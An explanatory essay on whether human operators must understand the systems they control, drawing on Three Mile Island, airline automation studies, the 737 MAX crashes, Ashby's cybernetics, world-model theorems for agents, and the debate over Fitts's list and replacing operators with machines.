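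The presidential commission that investigated the accident named the operators' actions as the main reason why a minor fault became a serious accident, but it also found their training greatly deficient. The simulator on which they had practised could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure, so they had never seen the combination they faced that morning. The same combination had occurred in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, understood how these parts of the plant affected one another and had warned in memos that other crews might do the same, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

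Woods and colleagues point out that the Three Mile Island accident did much to make "human error" a common explanation for disasters. They argue that an investigator should start from a mistaken action and ask what led competent people to take it. The operators at Three Mile Island erred partly because they were missing data and partly because they followed a rule of thumb that had worked every day until then. They knew less than they could have worked out from their displays, because nobody had taught them how to combine the readings.

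### What pilots know about their automation

Accidents are a poor basis for estimating how common such gaps are, because investigators look for them only after something has gone wrong. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, looked for them among working airline pilots. They studied the flight management system, a computer that can fly an aircraft along a route the pilots have entered or hold a single target they have set, such as an altitude or a heading. The system has many modes, each of which controls the aircraft differently, and it sometimes switches between them without a command from the pilot.

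An initial questionnaire went to 887 pilots of one airline who flew the Boeing 737-300, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Because so few pilots chose to answer, these percentages may not hold for pilots in general, and the incidents the respondents described are better evidence.

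In one of them, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They complied but left the old altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots began the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

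Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft in a simulator. The pilots soon learned the button sequences for ordinary tasks. Some could correctly describe how the automatic throttle behaves during take-off, but failed to use that knowledge when an instructor asked about abandoning a take-off. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not bring to mind when it matters.

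In the main experiment, twenty pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, for an average of about a thousand hours, and six were finishing their training. The researchers included events meant to expose gaps in the pilots' understanding, and asked them questions at quiet moments.

Just before take-off, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how he would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the engine levers forward to full take-off thrust. If the pilot only pulls them back, it pushes them forward again, so he has to disconnect it first. Sixteen of the twenty pilots left out this step. Three of them realised this when asked about it directly, and one of the four who answered correctly did not know why the step mattered. These were spoken answers, so they don't prove that sixteen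 pilots would have failed in a real emergency. Some said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to do so.

Few pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but unusual tasks exposed many gaps in their knowledge. Only three could name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode late in a descent, and seven knew none. During the final approach, the researchers removed the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its pointer disappeared from the display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the instrument.

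The experiment also found evidence that flying the aircraft had taught experienced pilots things that their training had not. Five of the six trainees at some point entered a new target and forgot to activate the mode that would follow it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. The experienced pilots also chose their modes to suit the situation. Near the ground they mostly used the simple controls, which let them keep looking up, and at high altitude they had time to program the computer. The trainees were much less sensitive to such differences.

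But experience doesn't correct every mistake. Pilots could get by with a few familiar methods, and situations that would have tested their understanding were rare. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this". Like the operator who had the drain rates reversed, a pilot can hold a wrong model for years if nothing he sees contradicts it. Sarter and Woods add that poor feedback from the displays makes this worse, because a pilot who can't see what the automation is doing has little chance to learn from it.

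The study covered one aircraft type and a small number of pilots more than thirty years ago, so its percentages do not apply to other cockpits. But the problem was more widespread. Learmount reports that a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) review later in the 1990s found considerable evidence that pilots often had a poor understanding of what automation does. The 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, in which the pilot had tried to overcome the autopilot by force, prompted the review.

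### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in these experiments could have found most of the answers in their manuals, but the first pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could not. Boeing had given this version of the aircraft larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, the company added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle.

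Boeing got the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a tail surface that moves when it should not. Pilots already had a procedure for that, which was to switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser.

On 29 October 2018, one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on a Lion Air 737 MAX leaving Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, pushed the nose down. The captain used a switch on his control column to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. He countered MCAS more than twenty times before handing over to his first officer, who corrected less strongly. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The other sensor had been reading correctly throughout. Boeing had designed an alert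 to show when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional indicator.

The pilots could feel the nose drop and see the trim wheel turning beside them. They knew of no function that would push the nose down, stop when they resisted and start again. A textbook runaway stabiliser moves continuously, so the pattern they saw did not match the fault Boeing expected them to recognise.

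Two other flights complicate this explanation. The day before the crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot who was riding in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor, adjusted the tail by hand and completed the flight. They did not know about MCAS either. Boeing and the FAA had told pilots about it by 10 March 2019, when it pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The crew switched off the motor, but they could not turn the tail by hand at the speed they had reached, so they restored the power. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Leaving MCAS out of the manual made the fault much harder to diagnose, but diagnosing it did not guarantee that the pilots could recover.

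### What operators find out for themselves

These cases all come from situations chosen because something went wrong or was likely to, and they make operators look badly informed. Studies of ordinary work give a different impression. The American social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff spent several years in the 1980s interviewing people whose workplaces were installing computers, and described them in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Some of her best material came from pulp and paper mills, where operators had run the process by walking around it, feeling the pulp and smelling the chemicals. One man told her he had judged how well his boiler was burning by its sound and the colour of the fire.

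Much of this knowledge had never been on any display, and the operators found it hard to put into words. When the mills moved them into control rooms, they lost most of it. Some did not at first believe the numbers on the screens because they could no longer check them against anything they could touch. They had to learn to picture the process from symbols. Zuboff distinguished this skill from the older one, which depended on the body and on being present.

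Zuboff thought the change brought gains as well as losses. A computer that controls a process also records it, and an operator who learns to use those records can see how one stage affects another far away, which nobody could do by touching the pulp. She coined the verb "informate" for this effect. Whether workers benefited depended a good deal on whether managers trained them and let them act on what they learned. Her interviews are strong evidence that operators had knowledge beyond their instruments, but weaker evidence that this knowledge was accurate, because she did not test whether the man who watched the fire controlled the boiler better than a colleague at a screen.

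Operators in modern control rooms can't smell the process, but they still find ways to learn about it. The psychologist Emilie Roth, then at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, explained in *Finishing the Interface Design* why she and her colleagues went to observe them. Researchers already saw monitoring in an emergency as active work guided by the operator's view of the situation, she wrote, but they commonly assumed that monitoring a plant in normal operation was more like a vigilance task, in which a person waits for a rare signal.

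Mumaw, Roth and colleagues reported that research in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* (2000). They observed operators at two nuclear plants with different control rooms, and found much the same difficulties and strategies at both. The hard part was usually picking out the few alarms and odd readings that mattered from the many that didn't, rather than noticing a faint sign of trouble against a quiet background. Even a healthy plant produces a steady stream of them, because equipment is under repair, a test is in progress or an instrument has failed.

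The operators got some of their information from sources other than the panels. They read the logs, questioned the outgoing crew at the change of shift, and telephoned or radioed colleagues in the plant, who could look at a pump or listen to it. An alarm that would worry an outsider means little to an operator who knows that a technician is testing the pump it monitors.

Operators also changed what the panels showed. An operator who wanted to know when a tank reached a certain level might move an alarm's threshold to that level and use the alarm as a reminder. Some left a chart recorder's door open to mark that recorder as the one to watch. In the terms of the two-tank example, they were creating new data to make up for what the designers had left out.

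Mumaw and colleagues studied how operators gather information, but did not measure how well they understood the plant as a whole. They also observed operators during normal operation, when there is time to make a telephone call. At Three Mile Island, the crew had only minutes to interpret a level reading that their training had taught them to trust. Even so, the field study is strong evidence against the idea that operators merely turn displayed data into actions. Operators also use what the last shift told them and what colleagues in the pump room report, and a device connected only to the panel would have neither source of information.

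## Must a controller understand the whole system to control it well?

The nuclear operators in that field study made an effort to learn more about their plants than the panels showed, but good control doesn't always depend on such knowledge. A cruise control, for example, holds a car's speed without any description of hills or engines. Mathematicians have worked out part of the minimum that any person or device needs to control a system, and psychologists have tested what people gain from knowing more.

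### How many responses a controller needs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described control as a game played on a table of outcomes. Each row stands for a disturbance, such as a draught or a rise in demand, and each column for a response that the controller can make. The controller sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Ashby required that no outcome appear twice in the same column, which rules out the easy tables where one response deals with several disturbances.

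Suppose the table has 12 rows, one for each disturbance, and 3 columns, one for each response. A control policy picks one cell in each row. Any particular outcome appears at most once in each column, so at most 3 of the 12 chosen cells can contain it. Every policy therefore produces at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, every policy produces at least *r*/*c* different outcomes.

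For example, suppose the demand on a boiler exceeds its normal level by 1 to 12 units of steam, and the operator has three burner settings that supply an extra 0, 4 or 8 units. Her best strategy is to use the lowest setting for demands of 1 to 4, the middle one for 5 to 8 and the highest for 9 to 12. This leaves a shortfall of 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. To get the same shortfall every time, she would need twelve settings.

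Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities *variety*, and this result the law of requisite variety. He usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

In bits, the boiler has log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, and two bits correspond to four outcomes.

The law limits what a controller with too few responses can achieve, and a controller that can't tell the disturbances apart is just as limited. But a controller can satisfy the law without knowing anything about boilers, for example by following a card that lists the right setting for each of twelve levels of demand. Having enough responses doesn't guarantee success either, because the table of outcomes may not include the one the operator wants.

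A controller can also manage with fewer responses if something else absorbs part of the disturbance. Ashby's example was the tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on Ashby's principle, calls this buffering. In a power station, a large tank or a heavy flywheel does the same job. If each outcome may appear *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*k* · *c*), so with *k* = 2, twelve disturbances and three responses can leave as few as two outcomes. Some bacteria need only two actions, swimming straight and tumbling to a new direction, to find food in a complicated environment.

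Dewhurst (1991, *The Status of Requisite Variety*) dismissed Ashby's law of requisite variety as "a limited tautology" and warned that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good ways to build a controller. Ashby had already conceded that the law does not depend on experiment, since it only concerns how one can arrange entries in a table.

Many controllers do not identify the disturbances they correct. A thermostat on a water bath reacts only when the temperature starts to fall, and it doesn't need to detect whether the cause was a cold flask or an open door. Ashby showed that a regulator that reacts only to errors can never be perfect. Its only information about disturbances comes from the errors they cause, so the better it suppresses those errors, the less information it has. In practice, small errors are usually harmless, and correcting them prevents large ones.

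### The good regulator theorem

Fourteen years later, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant made a much stronger claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They argued that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system well must make a model of it. They thought the brain, too, must learn by forming models of its surroundings. Their paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*.

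In their setting, the state of the system, *S*, and the regulator's response, *R*, together determine an outcome, *Z*. Conant and Ashby measured how much the outcome varies by its entropy,

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) · log *p*(*z*)

where *p*(*z*) is the share of occasions on which outcome *z* occurs. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and largest when all outcomes are equally common. An optimal regulator makes it as small as possible.

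The proof starts with a supposedly optimal regulator that, in one particular state, sometimes makes a response leading to outcome A and sometimes one leading to outcome B. If A occurs 60 per cent of the time across all states and B 40 per cent, the entropy is 0.97 bits. The regulator could choose the first response more often in that one state, and if this moved the overall split to 70 and 30, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. The original regulator would therefore not have been optimal. So in any given state, all the responses that an optimal regulator makes must lead to the same outcome.

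Such a regulator may still vary its response to the same state, for instance by pressing either of two buttons that do the same thing. One can keep a single response for each state and drop the others without changing any outcome. Conant and Ashby called the resulting mapping from states to responses a model of the system. They conceded that other regulators might be just as successful without being models, but considered these unnecessarily complex.

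The proof is valid, but "model" means very little in it. The card beside the boiler is a model in this sense because it assigns one setting to each level of demand. If a single setting suited every level, a switch stuck in that position would also qualify. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, complained in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the paper had the "most misleading title and summary" he might ever have seen in mathematics. He pointed out that a regulator that only copied the state of a complex system to its output would count as a model of that system.

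Two more of the theorem's assumptions make it hard to apply to operators. The proof assumes that the regulator can see the state directly, but the crew at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. The theorem also treats low entropy in the outcome as good regulation. Low entropy only means that the outcome is consistent, so a boiler that goes out every time would count as perfectly regulated, with an entropy of zero.

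Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that perform their tasks with apparently no internal model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes these agents as evidence that the 1970 theorem doesn't extend easily beyond its original setting. It proves a different result, that an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at a regulation task as if it had a model. This result is about how others can describe the agent, and an agent such as a thermostat doesn't need to know that description to do its task.

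### When a controller has to remember the state

Wentworth also repaired the theorem. In his version, the regulator has to infer the state from data instead of seeing it directly, and the aim is high expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes) instead of low entropy. When two sets of data justify the same beliefs about the state, the same response is best for both, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both alike. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends this version to cases where chance also affects the outcome. But a regulator could still behave this way without forming any beliefs, as the card does.

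Wentworth closed that gap with a regulator that receives some readings and must choose what to remember before it receives the data that determine its task. It stores as little as it can without making its later decisions worse. If two sets of early readings justify the same beliefs about the state, the best action for any given task is the same after either set, so remembering the difference would waste memory. If they justify different beliefs and the possible tasks are varied enough, the best actions differ for at least one task, and a regulator that didn't remember the difference would get that task wrong. The regulator's memory must therefore distinguish exactly those readings that justify different beliefs.

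Suppose the two leaking tanks of the previous section drain at the same rate, and an operator can measure each tank once, at the start of her shift. If all the orders she might receive concern the total, she only needs to write down the total. If someone may later ask her to bring either tank to a certain level, she has to write down both measurements.

The repaired theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has only one task. A shift supervisor who can't predict the day's problems is much closer to Wentworth's regulator, although no supervisor is optimal or keeps her memory to the minimum. Even then, the theorem only requires her to remember what she can infer about the plant's condition. That is less than understanding the whole plant, unless she is also unsure how its parts affect one another and has to infer that too.

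### What flexible agents must have learned

A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), proves that an agent capable of reaching many different goals must have learned a model of how its actions change the system, even if nobody built one into it. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. The model is a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and the action.

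The goals in the theorem are sequences. "Open the drain, bring the level down to 50, then close the drain" has three sub-goals, or a depth of three. The agent has to perform nearly as well as the best possible agent on all goals up to some depth *n*. If the best agent would succeed with probability *q*, this one must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ) · *q*, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

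√( 2 · *P* · (1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1) · (1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from giving the agent a choice between incompatible goals. Suppose a valve sticks on one attempt in five. The agent can try for the valve to stick at most *k* times in the next 50 attempts, or for it to stick more than *k* times. A good agent chooses the likelier goal. If *k* is 5, it chooses more than 5, and if *k* is 15, it chooses at most 15. It switches when *k* is about 10, which is one in five of the 50 attempts. The agent's choices depend on that figure even if it has never calculated it.

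For an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Depth of goals *n* | Error for an event with probability 0.5 | Error for an event with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.021 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

An agent that can handle longer sequences must have a more accurate model, but the right-hand column shows that it may still know very little about rare events. At a depth of 51, the possible error for an event that happens once in a hundred times is twice its probability, so an agent could act as though the event never happens and still be consistent with the theorem. Rare transitions may be the ones that matter most in a power station, and Richens and colleagues note that imperfect agents need not learn them.

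They also proved that an agent needs no world model if it pursues only goals it can reach with its next action. They constructed such an agent that acts optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its behaviour. An operator who only presses the button prescribed for each alarm is close to this case.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents that trained for longer could manage deeper goals, and the models recovered from their behaviour were more accurate. The models could be recovered even though every agent failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem excludes.

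The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption is false for a reactor whose core may melt. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the first assumption and extends the result to less general agents. Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent plans with that model or knows about it in any deeper sense. By this standard, an operator could have a model of her plant and be unable to describe it.

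A change to the system itself requires more of a controller than a new goal does. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision, knowing what has changed in its environment. The paper proves that if the agent decides optimally after every possible change to each variable, including random mixtures of changes, then in almost all cases its decisions are enough to work out a complete causal model of everything that affects its goal. Such a model records which quantities affect which others, so it can be used to predict what will happen when someone alters one of them. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, they are enough to work out an approximate model.

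The proof relies on finding the mixture of changes at which the agent switches from one option to the other. Suppose one change makes the first option better by 3 points, and another makes the second option better by 1 point. If the first change occurs with probability ¼ and the second with probability ¾, the two options are equally good, because ¼ · 3 = ¾ · 1. An observer who sees the agent switch at ¼ therefore learns that the first effect is three times as large as the second.

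Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment she hasn't seen used before. She cannot experiment on them. To judge which patients are at risk, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms. Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", where "understanding" means having a causal model.

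This conclusion applies to few controllers, because to be robust in Richens and Everitt's sense, an agent has to cope with a change to any variable in its environment, which no operator can do. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment. That is reasonable for a doctor who grades risks, but an operator changes the plant with every action. Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could do without this assumption, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with an extension to sequences of decisions. The causal model also covers only what affects the agent's goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a world model does not have to capture every aspect of the environment.

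Richens, Abel and colleagues compared the two theorems and found that coping with a changed system takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. Suppose the temperature and pressure in a vessel always rise and fall together. An operator can reach any combination the plant allows without knowing which one drives the other. If an engineer then fits a device that holds the pressure constant, the operator needs to know which drives which to predict the temperature.

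### Routine control without an explanation

If these results also describe people, someone with a single fixed goal should be able to control a system without understanding it. The psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) tested something close to this in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. They asked people to manage a simulated sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce, between 100 and 1,200, on each turn. The computer then displayed the output, and the manager tried to keep it at 9,000 tonnes. With output *P* in thousands of tonnes and workforce *W* in hundreds, the hidden rule was

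*P*(new) = 2 · *W* − *P*(last) + a random −1, 0 or 1

The minus sign makes the factory awkward to run. If the last output was 6 and the manager hires 900 workers, output rises to 12, ignoring the random part. If she keeps the same workforce, output falls back to 6 and keeps alternating between the two. To reach the target she has to choose *W* = (9 + *P*(last)) / 2, so 900 workers is the right choice only when the last output was already 9. Berry and Broadbent used the same equation in a second task, in which people tried to make a computer-simulated person friendlier.

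With practice, people kept the output on target more often, but they did not get better at answering written questions about how the system would respond. Explaining how to control the system improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to give reasons aloud for each decision. People who controlled the system better tended to answer the questions worse.

Other psychologists have since found less mysterious explanations for parts of this. Dienes and Fahey (1995) found that people who had practised the sugar task mostly knew what to do in situations they had already met. This suggests that they had memorised responses to particular outputs rather than worked out a rule. Their mapping from the factory's states to their own responses was a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, but it would not help them predict what the factory would do if they hired a different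 number of workers.

To explain the negative correlation, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) proposed that a good manager keeps the factory near its target and so sees only a few of the situations in the questionnaire, while a poor one sends the output all over the range and sees many more. Control room operators who keep a process steady will likewise learn little about how it behaves when it is unsteady.

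The practised managers could put some of their knowledge into words. Stanley, Mathews and colleagues (1989) had learners explain the task to newcomers who would then attempt it, and the explanations helped. But the learners' own control had usually improved well before they could give useful advice. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can learn to control a simple system before they can explain it, but weaker evidence that they could never explain it. The task also had only one control and one reading, and nothing in the factory broke.

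### Unfamiliar faults

Morris and Rouse (1985) used a more realistic system in *The Effects of Type of Knowledge upon Human Problem Solving in a Process Control Task*. In their simulated plant, fluid flowed through a network of tanks, and people opened and closed valves to keep up production while looking for familiar and unfamiliar faults. All four groups received basic instructions. The first received nothing else, the second also learned procedures for running the plant, the third learned the principles governing its behaviour, and the fourth learned both.

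A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, but they produced about the same amount, and no group was better at diagnosing unfamiliar faults. The people who had learned procedures kept the plant steadier, while learning the principles made no apparent difference to performance.

This result is some evidence against the view that operators need theory for emergencies. The principles may have been no use, or people who could recite them may not have thought of them when a fault occurred, like the pilots who didn't recall what they knew about the automatic throttle when they needed it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, practice in applying the principles to faults might have helped.

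In an earlier British study, Shepherd, Marshall and colleagues (1977) found much the same when they taught people to diagnose faults in a chemical plant from its control panel. Learning a set of diagnostic rules helped trainees with faults they had never seen, because they could use the rules to narrow down the possibilities from the pattern of readings. An account of how the plant worked gave no such advantage. Trainees with good rules could therefore manage without much theory, but whoever writes rules that work for new faults has to understand how a fault in one part of a plant affects instrument readings in another.

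Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) used a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system to compare training based on procedures with training based on how the system works. Twenty-five people trained on it extensively, and seventeen of them returned after eight months without practice. The type of training had little effect on how well they controlled the system, but it affected their strategies and how they pictured the system's structure.

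The accident at Three Mile Island suggests that somebody in the organisation needs to understand beforehand how the plant's parts interact. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer had foreseen the crew's mistake because he understood these interactions, but his warning never reached the plant. He had studied an earlier incident without a hundred alarms sounding around him, so his case cannot show that the same knowledge would have prevented the operators' mistake. Experiments have not shown that teaching operators general principles makes them better at diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

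### New methods and redesign

Understanding helps more clearly when people have to invent a procedure. Kieras and Bovair (1984), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught people to use a small panel of switches, buttons and lights. One group learned the procedures by rote. The other first learned that the panel controlled a weapon from *Star Trek*, and how power flowed from the ship through the weapon's components.

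The people who knew how the device worked learned the procedures about 28 per cent faster than the rote learners and remembered them better. Kieras and Bovair had also made some of the procedures needlessly long. Those who knew how the device worked found the shortcut about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the rote learners. In a second experiment, people had to work out the procedures for themselves, and those who knew the device's structure found this much easier.

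A third experiment tested which part of the explanation mattered. The *Star Trek* story, the descriptions of the components and the general principles contributed little. Knowing which control was connected to which component helped, because people could deduce the steps from that. This may explain why the results differ from those of Morris and Rouse, whose principles described how their plant behaved but not which valve to turn. The devices also differed in that nothing on the panel changed until someone pressed a switch, whereas the simulated plant kept running while its operators thought.

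Halasz and Moran (1983) found a similar pattern with a calculator that stores numbers in a stack, where each new number pushes the earlier ones down. Some people learned only the steps for typical problems, and others also learned how the stack worked. The two groups did equally well on routine problems, but those who understood the stack did much better on problems that needed a new method.

These studies show that a model helps people find new ways to use a device that stays the same. Changing the device is harder, and the best evidence that this requires understanding comes from the theorem on causal models rather than from experiments. Designers who alter a working plant have to predict the effects before anyone can learn them by practice. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would diagnose an MCAS malfunction was such a prediction. Its engineers knew how each part worked, but they misjudged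 how the parts and an uninformed crew would interact.

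## Under what conditions could a machine replace a human operator?

Boeing chose which tasks to leave to the 737 MAX's pilots, a kind of decision called function allocation. Designers traditionally make such decisions by asking whether a person or a machine does each task better. This comparison suggests that a machine could replace an operator completely if it did every task better.

### Fitts's list

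The comparison goes back to a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), which the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. They listed what people and the machines of the day each did better. They judged machines to be faster and more powerful, and better at repetitive work, calculation, doing many things at once, and holding information briefly before erasing it completely. In one experiment they cited, disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft after seeing their instruments. An autopilot would have reacted much faster.

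Machines have since extended all five of these advantages. They have also caught up on most of the six that the report gave to people:

| What people did better in 1951 | Position since then |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Overtaken for light, since instruments can register single photons |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Overtaken on many tasks, including face recognition |
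| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Partly overtaken, since learning programs find methods that their designers did not foresee |
| Storing a great deal and recalling the relevant part | Overtaken for storage, and largely for recall |
| Reasoning inductively, from examples to a rule | Overtaken in many fields by machine learning |
| Exercising judgement | Disputed |

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) gives chess, lip-reading and answering general knowledge questions as examples of activities in which computers could already surpass people, at least in some circumstances.

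It is harder to say whether a machine could replace an operator's judgement, which Fitts described as drawing on past experiences that resemble the present emergency without quite matching it. A trained neural network does something similar when a new case is close to those it was trained on, so the answer depends on how much the emergency differs from those cases. Fitts's report also warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build.

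### The paradox of comparing people with machines

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in such lists but objected to the comparison itself. To compare a person with a machine, designers have to describe both in the same terms, and the terms they use, such as speed, force and capacity, come from machines. Jordan argued that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable.

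Fitts had made much the same point a year earlier. If psychologists understood how a person performs a function, he wrote, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably build a device that followed the model. If nobody can build one, that only shows how little psychologists know. By then he also considered his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading". In 1987 the British psychologist James Reason described a paradox that makes the list unhelpful to designers. A machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, and only the ill-defined flexibility of a human being will do for the rest.

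de Winter and Dodou consider the paradox fallacious, because the 1951 list included human abilities that nobody could describe mechanistically. Their example is inductive reasoning, which no machine could then perform. But this example now counts against them, since they also mention that machine learning has brought inductive reasoning to computers. Fitts's version of 1962 has lasted better, because it treats the boundary between people and machines as a limit of current knowledge.

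Reason's paradox also wrongly assumes that a machine can only do what someone has described. Wiener's checkers programs learned to beat their programmers, who had never written down how to play that well. An exact description isn't enough either, because even a perfect account of how a boiler operator works is of little use to a device that can't see the fire.

### Partners or substitutes

Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary, so designers should ask how the two can work together. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes a case that fits this view. In 2009 an Airbus A320 lost both engines shortly after leaving New York. The captain judged that he could not reach an airport and chose to land on the Hudson River, while the flight control system kept the aircraft trimmed and worked out its best gliding speed, which pilots find hard to hold by hand.

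Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study human error, went further and rejected function allocation. They called the idea that a machine can simply replace a person a myth, because people and computers do not have fixed strengths and weaknesses. A new machine changes the work left to people, which creates strengths and weaknesses that nobody planned for. For example, the airline pilots Sarter and Woods studied had to keep track of which mode their computer was in, a problem that did not exist before the computer.

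de Winter and Dodou reply that theories of partnership do not tell an engineer whether to automate a particular function, and that they are hard to test. They defend Fitts's list as a scientific theory that predicts what companies will automate, rather than a recipe for designers. On their reading, its central claim is that a function goes to the machine when the machine does it better, where "better" includes cheaper. The prediction fits aviation and robotics fairly well, where machines have taken over routine control and left diagnosis and planning to people.

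But this central claim is also hard to test, because whenever a company automates a task, a defender can say that the machine was better in some respect, even if only in price. The individual entries were testable, and several no longer hold. The critics' point about remaining work is also compatible with full replacement, because it applies only where a person stays in the system, and an automatic lift has no operator whose work could change.

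### The argument for replacement in exact form

A precise version of Jordan's argument avoids lists of abilities. Let *h* be everything the displays have shown so far, together with every action the operator has taken. If her next action *u* depends on nothing else, her control policy π can be written

*u* = π(*h*)

Suppose the operator runs one power station and a device that follows π runs an identical one, in the same condition and with the same outside disturbances. Both receive the same first reading, so they take the same first action. The stations respond in the same way, so the second readings are also the same, and this continues for as long as the stations run. If the operator acts partly at random, π gives a probability for each action. Events then happen equally often at both stations, though individual actions may differ.

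To replace an operator, a machine would need to keep track of what happened earlier as well as the current readings. In the two-tank example, a device without memory could not work out how much each tank held, even if it had every number on the panel.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the operator uses only *h*. The nuclear operators in the field study by Mumaw, Roth and colleagues also read the logs, talked to the outgoing shift and used the telephone. If *z* is what they learned this way, their policy was π(*h*, *z*), and a device that receives only *h* can't follow that policy.

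Suppose a pump's alarm sounds 100 times a year, 80 times because a technician is testing it and 20 times because the pump has a real fault. The readings look the same in both cases, but the operator can find out which it is by telephoning the pump room. A device connected only to the panel has to treat all these alarms alike. Always stopping the pump would cause 80 needless stops, and never stopping it would miss all 20 faults. More computing power would not help the device distinguish tests from faults, but a link to the technicians' work schedule would.

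### What else replacement requires

A working substitute therefore depends on several conditions:

1. Everything the operator uses reaches the machine in a form it can read.
2. Someone can write down a good policy, or a machine can learn one.
3. The situations the machine meets resemble those it was prepared for.
4. The machine can act fast enough and in enough different ways.
5. When the machine fails, the plant has a safe condition to fall back on.
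6. Someone can verify the machine beforehand and will answer for what it does.

The first four determine whether the machine can do the job at all, and the last two whether anyone should let it.

Even a machine that can read every display will miss what the displays omit or get wrong. A device wired to the relief valve's light at Three Mile Island would also have registered the valve as shut. MCAS, an automatic system on the 737 MAX, acted on false readings from a single faulty sensor. Cummings therefore expects automation to work best where uncertainty is low and sensors are reliable. But a machine could catch things that people overlook. At Three Mile Island, a simple program with a steam table could have reported that the coolant was boiling, and the operators, not the automatic equipment, cut back the emergency water.

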